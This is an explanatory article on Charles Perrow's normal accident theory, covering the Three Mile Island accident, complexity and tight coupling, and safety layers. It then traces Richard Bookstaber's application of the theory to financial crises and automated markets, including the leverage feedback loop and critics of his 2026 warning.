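# Normal accidents in automated financial markets: complexity, tight coupling and the limits of safety layers

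## What is a normal accident?

A normal accident, or system accident, occurs when several failures, often small ones, interact in a way that nobody foresaw. The American sociologist Charles Perrow coined the term after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and made it the title of a 1984 book. He argued that some technologies will produce such accidents sooner or later, however carefully people run them, because their structure combines interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in unplanned sequences that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that there is no slack between steps, so a change in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene.

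Perrow based his theory on reactors, chemical plants, aircraft and ships. In an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow (2001) named global financial markets as a possible addition to the list of risky systems. Richard Bookstaber, a Wall Street risk manager, later explained market crises in Perrow's terms. Computers now carry out most trading on the large exchanges, and the question of whether the theory applies also arises for networks of AI agents. These agents are AI systems that act towards a goal, for example by placing orders or calling other software.

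### Three Mile Island

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, had two separate loops of water. High-pressure water in the primary loop carried heat from the reactor core to the steam generators, where the heat boiled water in the secondary loop. The steam drove a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, which held both water and steam, kept the primary loop at the right pressure.

*The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the accident, reconstructs the morning of 28 March almost second by second. A crew was clearing a clogged polisher, a machine that removes dissolved minerals from the water in the secondary loop. At 36 seconds after 4 a.m., the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped, probably because water had leaked into the air lines that worked the polishers' valves. The turbine shut down within two seconds. Less heat was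 now leaving the primary loop, so the pressure there rose and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened, as designed. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. The core still needed cooling because radioactive decay went on producing about 6 per cent of the earlier heat.

Three emergency pumps started, but no water reached the steam generators because a valve was closed on each of the two emergency lines. Workers had closed both valves for a test two days before, and the Commission never established why they were still closed, or closed again, that morning. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that showed the valves were closed, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other.

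The relief valve should have shut thirteen seconds into the accident, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The light on the control panel showed only that the electric power to the valve had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. In the first 100 minutes, some 32,000 gallons of coolant, over a third of the total, drained out of the primary loop.

The operators then made things worse, though they had a reason for what they did. The reactor vessel had no gauge for its water level, so they judged it from the level in the pressurizer. Two minutes into the accident, high-pressure injection pumps came on automatically and began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The pressurizer level kept rising. The operators had been trained never to let that tank fill completely, because without its cushion of steam the pressure becomes hard to control and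 the system may be damaged. So one of them stopped one pump and cut the other back to less than 100 gallons a minute. Soon afterwards the coolant began to boil. Steam bubbles in the reactor pushed water up into the pressurizer, raising its level further, and the operators, still sure they had plenty of water, started draining some off.

About a hundred alarms had gone off within minutes. The hot drain pipe below the relief valve might have revealed the leak, but that pipe normally ran hot because one valve or another was always leaking slightly. By the time someone closed a backup valve, at 6:22, water no longer covered the top of the core. More than half of the core melted. Little radioactivity escaped. In its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the two million people nearby received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem,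 a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and reports no detectable effects on health.

Perrow counts four failures here: the lost feedwater, the closed emergency valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. The plant could have coped easily with any one of them. The Commission put much of the blame on the operators and their training. Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, replied that most such errors become errors only in retrospect. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had faced the same stuck valve in 1977 and had also cut back the injection pumps. They avoided a serious accident, with the reactor at only about 9 per cent of capacity. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which built the equipment, then proposed warning every plant against cutting back. Their memo circulated within the company for months, partly because colleagues feared the opposite danger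 of an overfull pressurizer. The company sent the warning out after Three Mile Island. Some months later the new instructions proved dangerous at another plant, and the company moved them back towards the old ones. The right action depended on which accident was under way, which the operators could not tell.

The Davis-Besse episode also counts against Perrow's 1981 claim that the Three Mile Island accident was "not preventable". A warning had already described the same sequence of events, and the Commission pointed out that the accident would have been a minor inconvenience if the operators had left the injection pumps on. It is safer to say that the people involved could not recognise the accident in time with the instruments and instructions they had.

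### Complexity and coupling

In a linear interaction, one part affects the next in the expected order of production, or affects something outside that order in plain view. If a crane's hook fails above a boiler, the crane operator can see what is about to happen, even though nobody planned the connection between hook and boiler. Complex interactions happen outside the expected order and out of sight. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999) includes both links that nobody intended and links that designers intended but that are used so rarely that people forget them.

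Collins's *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents* quotes at length Perrow's case of an airliner over Iowa. A bundle of wires had chafed where it ran behind a coffee maker. One wire shorted to the coffee maker, and the extra current burned the insulation off the other wires. An electrical circuit breaker that should have tripped did not, and warning lights did not come on. The crew had to land the overweight aircraft at night without landing flaps or antiskid braking, and it ran off the end of the runway. Putting a coffee maker on an aircraft is simple, but this one caused trouble because it sat next to wiring that mattered for something else.

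Complexity in this sense has little to do with size or sophistication. Building fighter aircraft is elaborate but still mostly linear, while Perrow counts a university as complex. Complexity is also a matter of degree, since most interactions in any system are linear. Ohio University's *Normal Accidents*, a course summary of the book, suggests that perhaps 90 per cent of interactions are linear in vulnerable systems, compared with 99 per cent in others.

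Perrow's tests for complexity look for places where hidden links can form:

| Feature | Complex | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Unrelated parts sit close together | Parts stand apart |
| Connections | One part serves several subsystems | Each subsystem has its own |
| Feedback loops | Many, some of them unfamiliar | Few |
| Controls | Many, and they affect one another | Separate, with one purpose each |
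| Information | Operators infer it from indirect signs | Operators observe it directly |
| Knowledge of the process | Partial | Extensive |

Coupling concerns what happens after something has gone wrong. Perrow borrows the term from mechanics, where tight coupling means "no slack or buffer or give between two items". The tests here ask how much time and room for manoeuvre people have:

| Feature | Tight | Loose |
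|---|---|---|
| Time | The process cannot wait | The process can pause |
| Order of steps | Fixed | Changeable |
| Methods | Only one way to reach the goal | Several ways |
| Slack in supplies, equipment and staff | Little | Plenty |
| Buffers and substitutes | Only those that designers provided | People can improvise others |

Three Mile Island was both highly complex and tightly coupled. The reactor had no gauge for its water level, so operators had to rely on indirect information. Its steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, while Perrow reports that other firms' designs allowed 15 or 30. The faster design also let the reactor keep running when the turbine stopped, which avoided expensive downtime. Tight coupling usually brings a benefit of this kind, and complexity often does too, as when a chemical plant uses waste heat from one stage to warm another.

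Perrow used the two properties as the axes of a chart with four quadrants. A dam is linear and tightly coupled. Its failures are easy to understand, but once the wall breaks, nothing can hold the water back. Assembly-line production is linear and loosely coupled, so a fault in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end, and there is usually time to fix faults. A university is complex and loosely coupled. Its departments and committees affect one another in unplanned ways, but somebody can stand in for an absent teacher and the dean can withdraw a bad decision. Nuclear plants are complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow expects normal accidents in this quadrant.

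Perrow placed the systems by judgement, without a numerical scale, and critics have faulted him for this. A system's position can also change. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once rules on separation and narrow routes gave controllers more room. Perrow also got at least one large case wrong. In a postscript to the 1999 edition, he treated the Year 2000 computer problem, the fear that software would misread the new date, as the "quintessential" normal accident of the time. Two years later he conceded that the many failures that occurred had stayed isolated, partly because of earlier repairs, and that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

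### What "normal" means

Perrow calls accidents "normal" because of the structure of the system, not because they happen often. As he puts it, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." A system accident requires several things to go wrong together in a particular way, which seldom happens. Catastrophes are rarer still because they also need, for example, a toxic cloud, wind blowing it toward a town, and residents who are asleep. In 1981, Perrow forecast about sixteen more serious nuclear accidents or near accidents in the United States within five years. His later definition includes no such forecast, so it is harder to refute.

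Most accidents are component failure accidents, in which one or more parts fail and the consequences follow a path that designers could foresee. System accidents also begin with a failed part, but the failures then interact in ways that designers and trained operators neither anticipated nor understood. By Perrow's rough estimate, as Ohio University reports it, about a tenth of the 3,000 or so events that American nuclear plants reported each year were serious enough to count as accidents. He estimated that perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of those were system accidents, which works out to 15 to 30 a year.

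Component failure accidents can be just as deadly. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, but Perrow does not count it as a system accident because the designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. He says the same of Chernobyl and the space shuttle Challenger. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) calls an accident normal only when everyone tries very hard to play safe and failures still interact and spread. He therefore declined to call the 2008 financial crisis a normal accident. Tight coupling had let the failures cascade, but regulators, investors and the banks' own risk assessors had given warnings for years, and firms that were making a great deal of money ignored them.

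Three Mile Island fits the strict condition badly. Perrow concedes in his encyclopedia article that people at the company running the plant did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. He argues that trying harder would not have been enough in the end, but a single accident at such a plant cannot establish that.

### The organisational dilemma

Perrow argues that better training or better managers would not be enough, partly because tight coupling and complexity make opposite demands on an organisation. Tight coupling calls for central command, since events move fast, the steps must come in a fixed order, and only those at the top can see the whole system. Staff therefore need to carry out rehearsed orders at once and without argument. But when small failures combine in a new way, as they can in a complex system, the people closest to them have the best chance of working out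 what is happening, and they need the freedom to depart from the manual.

A nuclear plant needs both central command and local discretion, whereas a dam can manage with only the first and a university with only the second. Perrow recognised this need but writes that "we could not find a way to have both." The operators at Three Mile Island followed a general rule against filling the pressurizer, which was the wrong thing to do in that accident. Someone free to disregard the rule might have saved the core. But in a plant where the steam generators can boil dry in two minutes, staff who disregard rules whenever they see fit are also dangerous. Perrow found that managers of risky systems tended to centralise too much, and he saw no remedy short of a massive redesign that would reduce efficiency. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous technologies for long periods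 with very few serious failures, are more hopeful.

### Safety layers

Engineers usually respond to an accident by adding another safety layer, meaning any device, rule or backup intended to prevent or contain failure. Perrow accepts that these layers prevent many accidents, but he argues that each one is also another part that can fail and can interact with the rest of the system. The misleading light at Three Mile Island was one such addition. The relief valve had failed once before in the same unit, when operators had no easy way to tell whether it was open. A light was then added, but it showed the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan, a piece of zirconium sheet that a safety committee had insisted on came loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused part of the fuel to melt.

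A backup helps only if it does not fail together with the thing it backs up. In a common-cause failure, supposedly independent safeguards fail at the same time because they share a weakness. Engineers guard against this by adding components, but Perrow draws on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who argued that the added complexity was itself a main source of such failures.

Safety layers both caused and helped expose a false alarm of a missile attack on the United States in 1980. NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks, continually sent its command posts a message to confirm that the line was working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with the number of missiles set to zero. When a 46-cent chip failed, the zero became a 2, and bomber crews started their engines. The satellites and radar, which did not depend on that chip, had detected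 no launch, so staff were able to establish within three minutes that the alarm was false.

Safeguards can also change how people behave. Collins recounts an example from the book in which ships used to stop or creep along in fog, until radar made their captains feel able to speed up. This worked while the other ships were slow or stationary, but as more ships acquired radar and sped up too, collisions followed. Perrow's cases show that a safety layer can cause an accident, but not how often the added risk outweighs the protection, because his collection leaves out the accidents that safeguards prevented.

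### Some market terms

In financial markets, an order book is an exchange's electronic list of outstanding offers to buy and sell a security. Suppose the best offers to buy a share are for 100 shares at $10.00, 300 at $9.98 and 500 at $9.90. Someone who sells 600 shares at once uses up the first two offers and part of the third, and the price drops by ten cents. When a book is thin, meaning it has few offers in it, a modest sale can move the price a long way. Most orders now come from trading algorithms, programs that decide what to buy or sell, when and at what price, and send the orders without a person approving each one.

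Leverage is the ratio of an investor's total assets to the investor's own capital. A fund with $100 million of assets, bought with $10 million of its own money and $90 million of borrowed money, has a leverage of 10. If the assets lose 5 per cent of their value, the fund has $95 million of assets and $5 million of capital, so its leverage rises to 19. To get back to 10, it would have to sell $45 million of assets and use the proceeds to repay debt. After such a loss, a lender or broker may make a margin call, which is a demand for more cash or collateral, often within a day or less. If the investor cannot pay, the investor or the broker has to sell assets.

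A market circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading when a price moves too far too fast. The pause is meant to give people time to find out what is happening and decide whether they still want to trade.

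## How did Bookstaber apply the theory to financial markets?

Perrow himself said little about finance. Min and Borch (2022) point out in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* that the first edition of *Normal Accidents* does not address financial markets. They found about three pages on financial systems in the afterword to the 1999 edition, with high-speed trading mentioned in passing and no systematic analysis. Elsewhere in the afterword, Perrow remarks that reinsurers, the firms that insure insurance companies, made so much money from moving premiums between currencies that it paid them to insure more property. This remark is about incentives and does not treat the market as a risky system in its own right.

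By then Stephen Mezias had applied the theory to a financial collapse. His *Financial meltdown as normal accident* (1994) studied the American savings and loan associations, which collected savings and lent them to home buyers. In the associations' early days, according to Starbuck and Pant's *Trying to Help S&Ls*, depositors could withdraw their money only at substantial cost. In Perrow's terms that cost was slack, because it kept a scare from emptying an association overnight. By the 1980s the associations were paying high interest on deposits that savers could move quickly, while their old mortgages earned low rates fixed for decades, and hundreds of associations failed. Starbuck and Pant argue that long-term trends had made a disaster of some size inevitable. But the collapse took most of a decade, which fits badly with a theory about failures that develop too fast for the people in charge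 to respond.

### Complexity from derivatives, coupling from leverage

Richard Bookstaber earned a doctorate in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, moved to Wall Street in 1984 and later managed risk at the investment banks Morgan Stanley and Salomon Brothers. His book *A Demon of Our Own Design* came out in April 2007, and its eighth chapter is titled "Complexity, Tight Coupling, and Normal Accidents".

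The book starts from a puzzle, which Bookstaber describes in *The Paradox of Market Risk*, VPM's excerpt from the first chapter. American economic output varied only half as much from year to year as it had 50 years earlier, yet financial crises had become more frequent and more severe. The triggers seemed too small for the damage. Little out of the ordinary preceded the crash of 1987, and traders had seen the Russian default of 1998 coming. He concluded that the danger lay in the structure of the markets and in things that people usually count as progress, such as faster trading, worldwide links and new products to suit every investor. The calm in the wider economy ended with the recession that began in December 2007, but the argument about market structure can still hold without it.

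Bookstaber presented the argument to the Financial Services Committee of the US House of Representatives on 2 October 2007, two months after losses on subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit) had begun to disrupt other markets. In *Fighting Demons*, the printed version of his written testimony, Bookstaber (2008) traces complexity mainly to derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Many derivatives respond unevenly to that price. For example, an option to sell a share at $100 hardly changes in value when the share falls $5 from $150, but gains about $5 when the share falls $5 from $70. A firm with thousands of such contracts can lose almost nothing from a small market move one month and a great deal from a similar move the next.

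Derivatives also link assets that have no economic connection. Before 2007, banks packed subprime mortgages into collateralised debt obligations, bundles of loans and bonds whose income they divided among investors. The same bundle might hold a bond from a sound energy company and another from a weaker financial firm. When investors wanted to reduce their exposure to the bundle or protect themselves against it, they traded the bonds inside, and the prices of those bonds began to move together. Bookstaber compared the subprime loans to a child who brings a cold to a birthday party, because they spread trouble to the other assets in the bundle.

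The bundle is a good financial counterpart to Perrow's coffee maker, which caused trouble because of the wiring it sat next to. The uneven payoffs fit less well, because Perrow reserved "complex" for interactions that people do not expect or cannot see, and a dealer can calculate how an option will respond. Such payoffs add complexity in his sense when nobody knows who holds the contracts or what the holders will have to do after a large market move. Bookstaber also wrongly attributed the Three Mile Island accident to a clogged relief valve. The valve had stuck open, and the clog was in a polisher.

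Bookstaber's definition of tight coupling is close to Perrow's, and his examples were a space shuttle launch, a nuclear plant approaching criticality and baking bread. Perrow's chart also classes baking bread as tightly coupled, but as a linear system, like a dam. So tight coupling alone does not make a market prone to normal accidents.

Bookstaber argued that tight coupling in markets comes from mechanical selling. When a price falls, a rule or a lender makes someone sell, which lowers the price further and sets off more sales. A computer program can drive this cycle, but leverage does so more often. Leverage also creates hidden links between assets, because an investor who needs cash and cannot sell one asset will sell another. In Bookstaber's account, leverage therefore increases both complexity and coupling, which Perrow treated as separate dimensions.

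### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of leading American shares, fell by more than 20 per cent. Bookstaber was at Morgan Stanley at the time. In the chapter that VPM reproduces, he writes that he took part in "knocking the legs out from under the market".

Bookstaber blamed portfolio insurance, which was a trading rule rather than an insurance contract. A pension fund that wanted to limit its losses sold shares, or more often futures on a share index, as prices fell, and bought them back as prices rose. In a simplified example, a fund has $100 million and wants to keep at least $80 million, so it has a cushion of $20 million. Its rule is to hold four times the cushion in shares, so it holds $80 million in shares and the rest in cash. If shares fall by 5 per cent, the fund loses $4 million and its cushion shrinks to $16 million.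 The rule now allows only $64 million in shares, but the fund still holds $76 million, so it must sell $12 million.

The rule protects a single fund well enough, as long as someone will buy at close to the current price. In 1987 many large funds were following similar rules. Their sales pushed prices down, and lower prices shrank every fund's cushion, which triggered more selling by the programs. Each fund had added a safety layer to its own portfolio, assuming it could sell before prices fell much further.

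Portfolio insurance cannot fully explain the crash, because share prices also fell steeply that month in countries where few investors used it. The danger was also partly foreseeable. Anyone who knew the rule and how much money followed it could estimate how much selling a given fall would cause, but investors did not have a clear view of that total or of how few buyers there would be.

### Long-Term Capital Management in 1998

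Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund (a private, lightly regulated investment fund), had a leverage of about 25 at the start of 1998. Russia defaulted on its debt that August. LTCM had little money in Russia, but within weeks it was close to collapse.

Bookstaber (2009), in *Testimony of Richard Bookstaber*, written for a House science subcommittee, explains how losses on Russian debt spread to LTCM. Other investors had borrowed heavily to buy the debt. When it lost its value, they needed cash for their lenders but could no longer sell their Russian holdings, so they sold assets that still had buyers, including Danish mortgage bonds. LTCM had borrowed heavily to hold the same bonds, and when their prices fell, it had to sell too.

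The two markets were connected because some of the same people had borrowed to own both assets, not because of anything in the Russian or Danish economy. Bookstaber's other example is from 1980, when the price of silver collapsed. The Hunt family of Texas, who had bought silver with borrowed money, had to meet margin calls and sold whatever else they could. They happened to own cattle, so the price of cattle began to follow the price of silver.

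This part of his argument comes closest to Perrow's idea of interactive complexity. In a plant, trouble often comes from one component that serves several subsystems. In these crises, the shared component was an investor's balance sheet, which outsiders could not see. LTCM's managers could have studied Russian risk carefully and still had no reason to connect it with Danish mortgages.

The risk models of the time did not capture the connection either. Banks relied on value-at-risk, or VaR, an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose on a bad day. In the simple form that Bookstaber describes, an analyst ranks the last 250 trading days by how the current portfolio would have done and takes the 25th worst result. Losses should be larger than that on about one day in ten. He thought VaR a good guide most of the time, but it assumes that tomorrow will resemble the past year, and in no ordinary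 year would Danish bonds have fallen because of Russia. VaR can also make a crisis worse. When prices start to swing, the estimate rises, and lenders and possible buyers pull back just when sellers need them. Bookstaber believed that this had probably happened in the Asian crisis of 1997. Every firm could manage its own risk prudently, on the information it had, and still add to the danger for all.

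The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together a group of banks that took over LTCM, and the demands for it to sell assets stopped. A similar chain of events in August 2007 had no such visible explanation. Over a few days, many hedge funds that traded shares by mathematical rules suffered large losses, in some cases over 30 per cent. These funds did not hold subprime mortgages and had hedged carefully against most market risks. Bookstaber, who had run a fund of this type until June, told Congress in October that nobody knew what had set off the losses, because nobody had the data. He suspected high leverage and a link to the subprime trouble. Perrow's test is whether the people involved can understand events as they happen, and by that test August 2007 is a stronger case of a normal accident than the crash of 1987.

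### The leverage loop in numbers

Bookstaber described the cycle of forced selling in words, but a small calculation shows when it fades and when it grows. Suppose a fund holds assets worth 100, of which 10 is its own capital, and its lenders limit its leverage, the ratio of assets to capital, to 10. If prices fall by 2 per cent, the fund has assets of 98 and capital of 8. That capital supports assets of only 80, so the fund must sell 18.

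Suppose also that selling 18 lowers the price by 1 per cent. The fund loses another 0.8 on its remaining assets of 80, which leaves 79.2 in assets and 7.2 in capital. It can now support 72, so it must sell 7.2 more. If price falls stay in proportion to the amount sold, the next rounds look like this:

| Round | Price fall | Fund must sell | Assets after the sale | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 18 | 80 | 8 |
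| 2 | 1% | 7.2 | 72 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 2.6 | 69.1 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 0.14% | 0.9 | 68.1 | 6.8 |

By the time the loop fades, an outside shock of 2 per cent has become a total fall of about 3.6 per cent, and the fund has lost almost a third of its capital.

The general rule follows from the same steps. Let A be the fund's assets, L its leverage and r the fractional fall in price. The fund loses rA, which leaves assets of A − rA and capital of A/L − rA. Multiplying that capital by L gives the assets it can still support, A − LrA. The difference between what it has and what it can support is the amount it must sell:

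(A − rA) − (A − LrA) = (L − 1)rA

With L at 10, r at 2 per cent and A at 100, this gives 18, as before. Let k be the fractional price fall that each unit of sales causes. The next price fall is then about k(L − 1)A times the last one. Successive falls shrink if this factor is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

In the table, the factor starts at 0.5. Suppose buyers are scarcer, so that selling 18 lowers the price by 3 per cent instead of 1. The factor now starts at 1.5, and the opening fall of 2 per cent leads to further falls of 3 per cent and then 3.6 per cent. A single fund shrinks as it sells, so A drops and the loop eventually slows, but by then prices have fallen by about 13 per cent and the fund has lost four-fifths of its capital. In a real crisis the loop may not slow in this way. Falling prices can force other leveraged funds to sell too, so the relevant A grows to include theirs,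 and k rises as buyers wait for lower prices.

Portfolio insurance follows the same formula, with the multiple of the cushion in place of leverage. The fund in the 1987 example kept four times its cushion in shares, so when its $80 million of shares fell 5 per cent, it had to sell 3 × 0.05 × $80 million, or $12 million. A pension fund with no debt could therefore behave like a leveraged one.

The calculation also shows why such a market can look safe for years. The factor depends on how much leveraged investors hold in total and on how many buyers would turn up in a bad week. Because nobody can observe the number of buyers in advance, the factor can rise from 0.9 to 1.1 without any visible change in the market.

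### The trouble with adding rules

Bookstaber told Congress that markets need regulation. A bank that designs a new derivative or lends more to a hedge fund keeps the profit, while everyone in the market bears the added risk of a crisis. But he also thought regulation could make matters worse. If leverage and derivatives grow freely and regulators then add layers of rules, the rules add to the complexity that caused the trouble. He noted that mandated safety measures had led to complications at Three Mile Island, at Chernobyl and in the 1996 crash of a ValuJet airliner.

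Yet Bookstaber himself wanted regulators to have several new powers. He said they should limit leverage, restrain what he called the "arms race" of innovative products, and be able to impose circuit breakers "by whatever guise" in a crisis. He argued that these measures address the source of the trouble, and the formula supports this for leverage limits. In the example with few buyers, a fund with the same assets but a leverage of 5 would start with a factor of 0.67 instead of 1.5, and its sales would die out.

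The design of such a limit matters more than the testimony suggests. The fund in the example sells because it has to get back to a leverage of 10. A legal ceiling that regulators enforced every day would force the same sales as a nervous lender. A limit helps when it keeps funds' leverage well below the level at which they would be forced to sell, so that they can absorb a loss and wait.

Bookstaber argued that circuit breakers let investors under pressure negotiate with their creditors, look for cash and find buyers. He cited two successes, the rescue of LTCM and the crash of 1987, in which he said that "so-called circuit breakers" had stemmed the selling. But American exchanges had no market-wide circuit breakers in October 1987. A presidential commission under Nicholas Brady recommended them in its report on the crash in January 1988, and the exchanges adopted them later that year. Bookstaber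 may have had in mind a short halt in share-index futures trading in Chicago on 20 October, the day after the crash, but that halt was improvised and came after the worst fall. The rescue of LTCM is the better example of breaking the coupling, although it relied on negotiation among a few large creditors rather than on a rule.

He also proposed a public fund that would buy the assets of failing firms. The hedge fund Citadel had recently done this with two other funds, Amaranth and Sowood. Both still went out of business, so their owners bore the consequences, but their assets did not all reach the market at once. In the formula, such a large buyer lowers k.

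All of this depends on information, and Bookstaber compared financial regulators to air-crash investigators without flight recorders. He wanted a government risk manager who could see the positions and leverage of the large firms. Steven Schwarcz, a law professor at Duke University who testified at the same hearing, doubted that disclosure would achieve much. In *Systemic Risk* (2008), the House Committee on Financial Services' record of the hearing, he argues that investors can already negotiate for the information they need but have little reason to care about harm to third parties. This is a sound objection to publishing the data, but a weaker one to giving them to a regulator, whose job is to care about third parties. Schwarcz also argues that crises can arise in endless ways and that rules against all of them would choke the economy, which is harder to answer. He preferred a public lender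 or buyer of last resort, which is useful whatever the cause of a crisis.

Bookstaber's answer to unforeseeable causes was simplicity. He ended his testimony with the example of the cockroach, which has survived for hundreds of millions of years by running away from any puff of wind. The cockroach is not the best design for any one environment, but it copes when the environment changes. Bookstaber later also praised the simple leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets and requires no assumptions about how prices move together. He admitted that it treats safe and risky assets alike, which may tempt banks towards the risky ones, and that it leaves out debts off the balance sheet.

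In *The Global Crisis of 2007–2009* (2010), Guillén and Suárez called the 2008 crisis a normal accident, a label that Perrow rejected in *The meltdown was not an accident* (2010). Guillén and Suárez would let finance stay complex and innovative but make it much less tightly coupled, whereas Bookstaber wanted to reduce both complexity and coupling. If leverage does produce hidden links as well as speed, cutting it would reduce both to some extent.

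### The 2026 essay and its critics

Bookstaber returned to the theory in March 2026 in a *New York Times* article, *I Predicted the 2008 Financial Crisis. What Is Coming May Be Worse* (Bookstaber, 2026). He argued that people were wrong to analyse the risks in the news one at a time. Private credit, the AI boom, Taiwan and Iran were, he wrote, "different entry points into the same underlying structure", a complex and tightly coupled system in which the source of a shock matters less than how fast it spreads.

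Private credit, which is lending to companies by investment funds rather than banks, had grown to about $2 trillion. The loans rarely change hands, so nobody is sure what they would sell for, and many of the borrowers are software firms whose business AI might replace. Some investors had already begun to withdraw money from the funds. Private credit was also paying for many of the data centres and chips behind AI, and ten companies, notably the AI giants, made up more than a third of the value of the S&P 500 share index. An energy shock from the conflict with Iran would raise the cost of running data centres, and a blockade of Taiwan would cut off their chips. As in 1998, investors who need cash will sell whatever they can, which in this case means large technology shares rather than private loans.

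The essay uses Perrow's terms loosely. A blockade would slow the building of data centres over months, which leaves far more time to react than the operators at Three Mile Island had. Bookstaber could also list the links in a newspaper article, so they are hardly hidden. Only the sale of technology shares by investors trapped in private credit could happen fast, and its size depends on information that the public does not have. *How AI boom exposes investors to risk* (Wu, 2026) reports that the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, also raised concerns about funding, warning in June that money for AI was flowing through loosely regulated private credit.

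The economist Dean Baker replied in *The AI Bubble, Like the Housing Bubble, Is a Big Problem* that the story is much simpler, because the bubble is what matters and the financial machinery around it is secondary. After inflation, American house prices rose by 70 per cent between 1996 and 2006, while rents barely rose. Home building reached 6.7 per cent of national output in late 2005 and fell to 2.4 per cent by 2010. Baker argues that this lost spending, together with cuts by poorer homeowners, was enough to cause the Great Recession. He thinks AI shares are also in a bubble. If their prices were reasonable, he argues, other lenders would step in when private credit dried up. Because he thinks the shares are overpriced, he says something will burst the bubble, and he names cheap Chinese AI as another possible trigger.

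Baker and Bookstaber are answering partly different questions, since Baker asks why the economy shrank and Bookstaber asks why markets seized up. In 1987, mechanical selling made share prices collapse, but no recession followed. A theory of tight coupling can therefore be right about how a crash spreads and still explain little about how much harm it does outside the markets. Baker's account, however, does not explain why a Russian default ruined a fund with hardly any money in Russia.

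Leverage figures provide a more direct check on the 2026 warning. In *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders*, published in late November, Furman (2026) argues that an AI bust would probably not spread as losses did in 2008. Before that crisis, the firms that held the risky assets had leverage of 30 to 40 or more and financed long-term loans with overnight borrowing. The funds that make many of today's private loans have about one dollar of debt for every dollar of capital, a leverage of 2, and their debts come due closer to when their loans do. By the formula above, a given price fall would force the pre-crisis firms to sell about 30 to 40 times as much per dollar of assets as these funds.

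Furman also expects lenders to be less surprised this time. Bonds of CoreWeave, a company that borrows to buy AI chips and rents them out, were yielding about 15 per cent, so their buyers plainly knew they might not be repaid. But he thinks a hidden problem is most likely to be in the financial system, partly because banks lend to the private lenders. The five largest AI spenders are also relying more on new borrowing, which paid for about 9 per cent of their capital spending in 2024 and about a third in the year to mid-2026.

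## How complex and how tightly coupled are automated markets?

Min and Borch place automated markets in the complex and tightly coupled quadrant of Perrow's chart, alongside nuclear plants. They relied on judgement, as Perrow had, so the classification is only as reliable as the answers to the separate tests of complexity and coupling.

### The tests for complexity

Min and Borch begin with the number of trading venues, counting 13 American stock exchanges. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), a rule proposal from the American market regulator, lists 17 in operation and three approved to open, compared with eight in 2005. Since the end of 2024, more than half of all share trading has regularly taken place away from the exchanges, in private trading systems and with dealers. The number of venues alone doesn't show how complex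 or tightly coupled the market is, because Perrow's tests concern the links between them.

Unrelated parts of automated markets sit physically close together. Lee (2026) notes in *Event definition and the branching ratio* that in 2016–17 the exchanges worked from three data centres in New Jersey, at Mahwah, Carteret and Secaucus. The order book links unrelated traders even more closely. A pension fund that sells shares over a whole day and a program that holds them for a second have unrelated aims, but each moves the price that the other sees.

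Some parts also serve many users. Two processors, one for shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and one for those listed on Nasdaq, combine quotes from all the exchanges into an official national best price. Three companies run 12 of the 17 exchanges. Brunnermeier and Landau (2026), in *The next financial crisis could spiral into mutual destruction*, suggest that AI could become another shared part. If many institutions rely on the same AI models and data, they will react alike when different reactions are most needed. The two economists consider AI's effect on financial stability still largely hypothetical.

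Feedback loops are everywhere, because every algorithm responds to an order book that its own orders change. The controls also affect one another. Under the trade-through rule, an American exchange generally may not fill an order at a worse price than another exchange is displaying, so it has to send the order there or return it. Exchanges and brokers have created special order types to work within the rule, and each new type has to work with the others. In June 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the rule, partly because it makes markets more complex, though the agency also attributes the complexity to new technology and other rules.

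Traders also have to infer a good deal from indirect signs. On the median exchange, trades against hidden orders rose from 16 per cent of share volume in early 2015 to 31 per cent in the spring of 2025. Even the official best price is often briefly wrong. When a low-priced, heavily traded share moves up a cent, news of the higher bid on one exchange usually reaches the processor before news that the old offer on another has gone. For about half a millisecond, the feed shows a bid and an offer at the same price, although the offer no longer exists. In Lee's data on Intel shares, 96 per cent of price moves passed through a false state like this.

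Perrow's last test concerns knowledge of the process. Kumiega, Sterijevski and Van Vliet (2016) point out in *Beyond the Flash Crash* that trading firms keep their algorithms and network layouts secret, and that somebody installs new hardware or software every day. The operators at Three Mile Island had drawings of their plant, even though they did not fully understand it, but nobody has equivalent drawings of an automated market.

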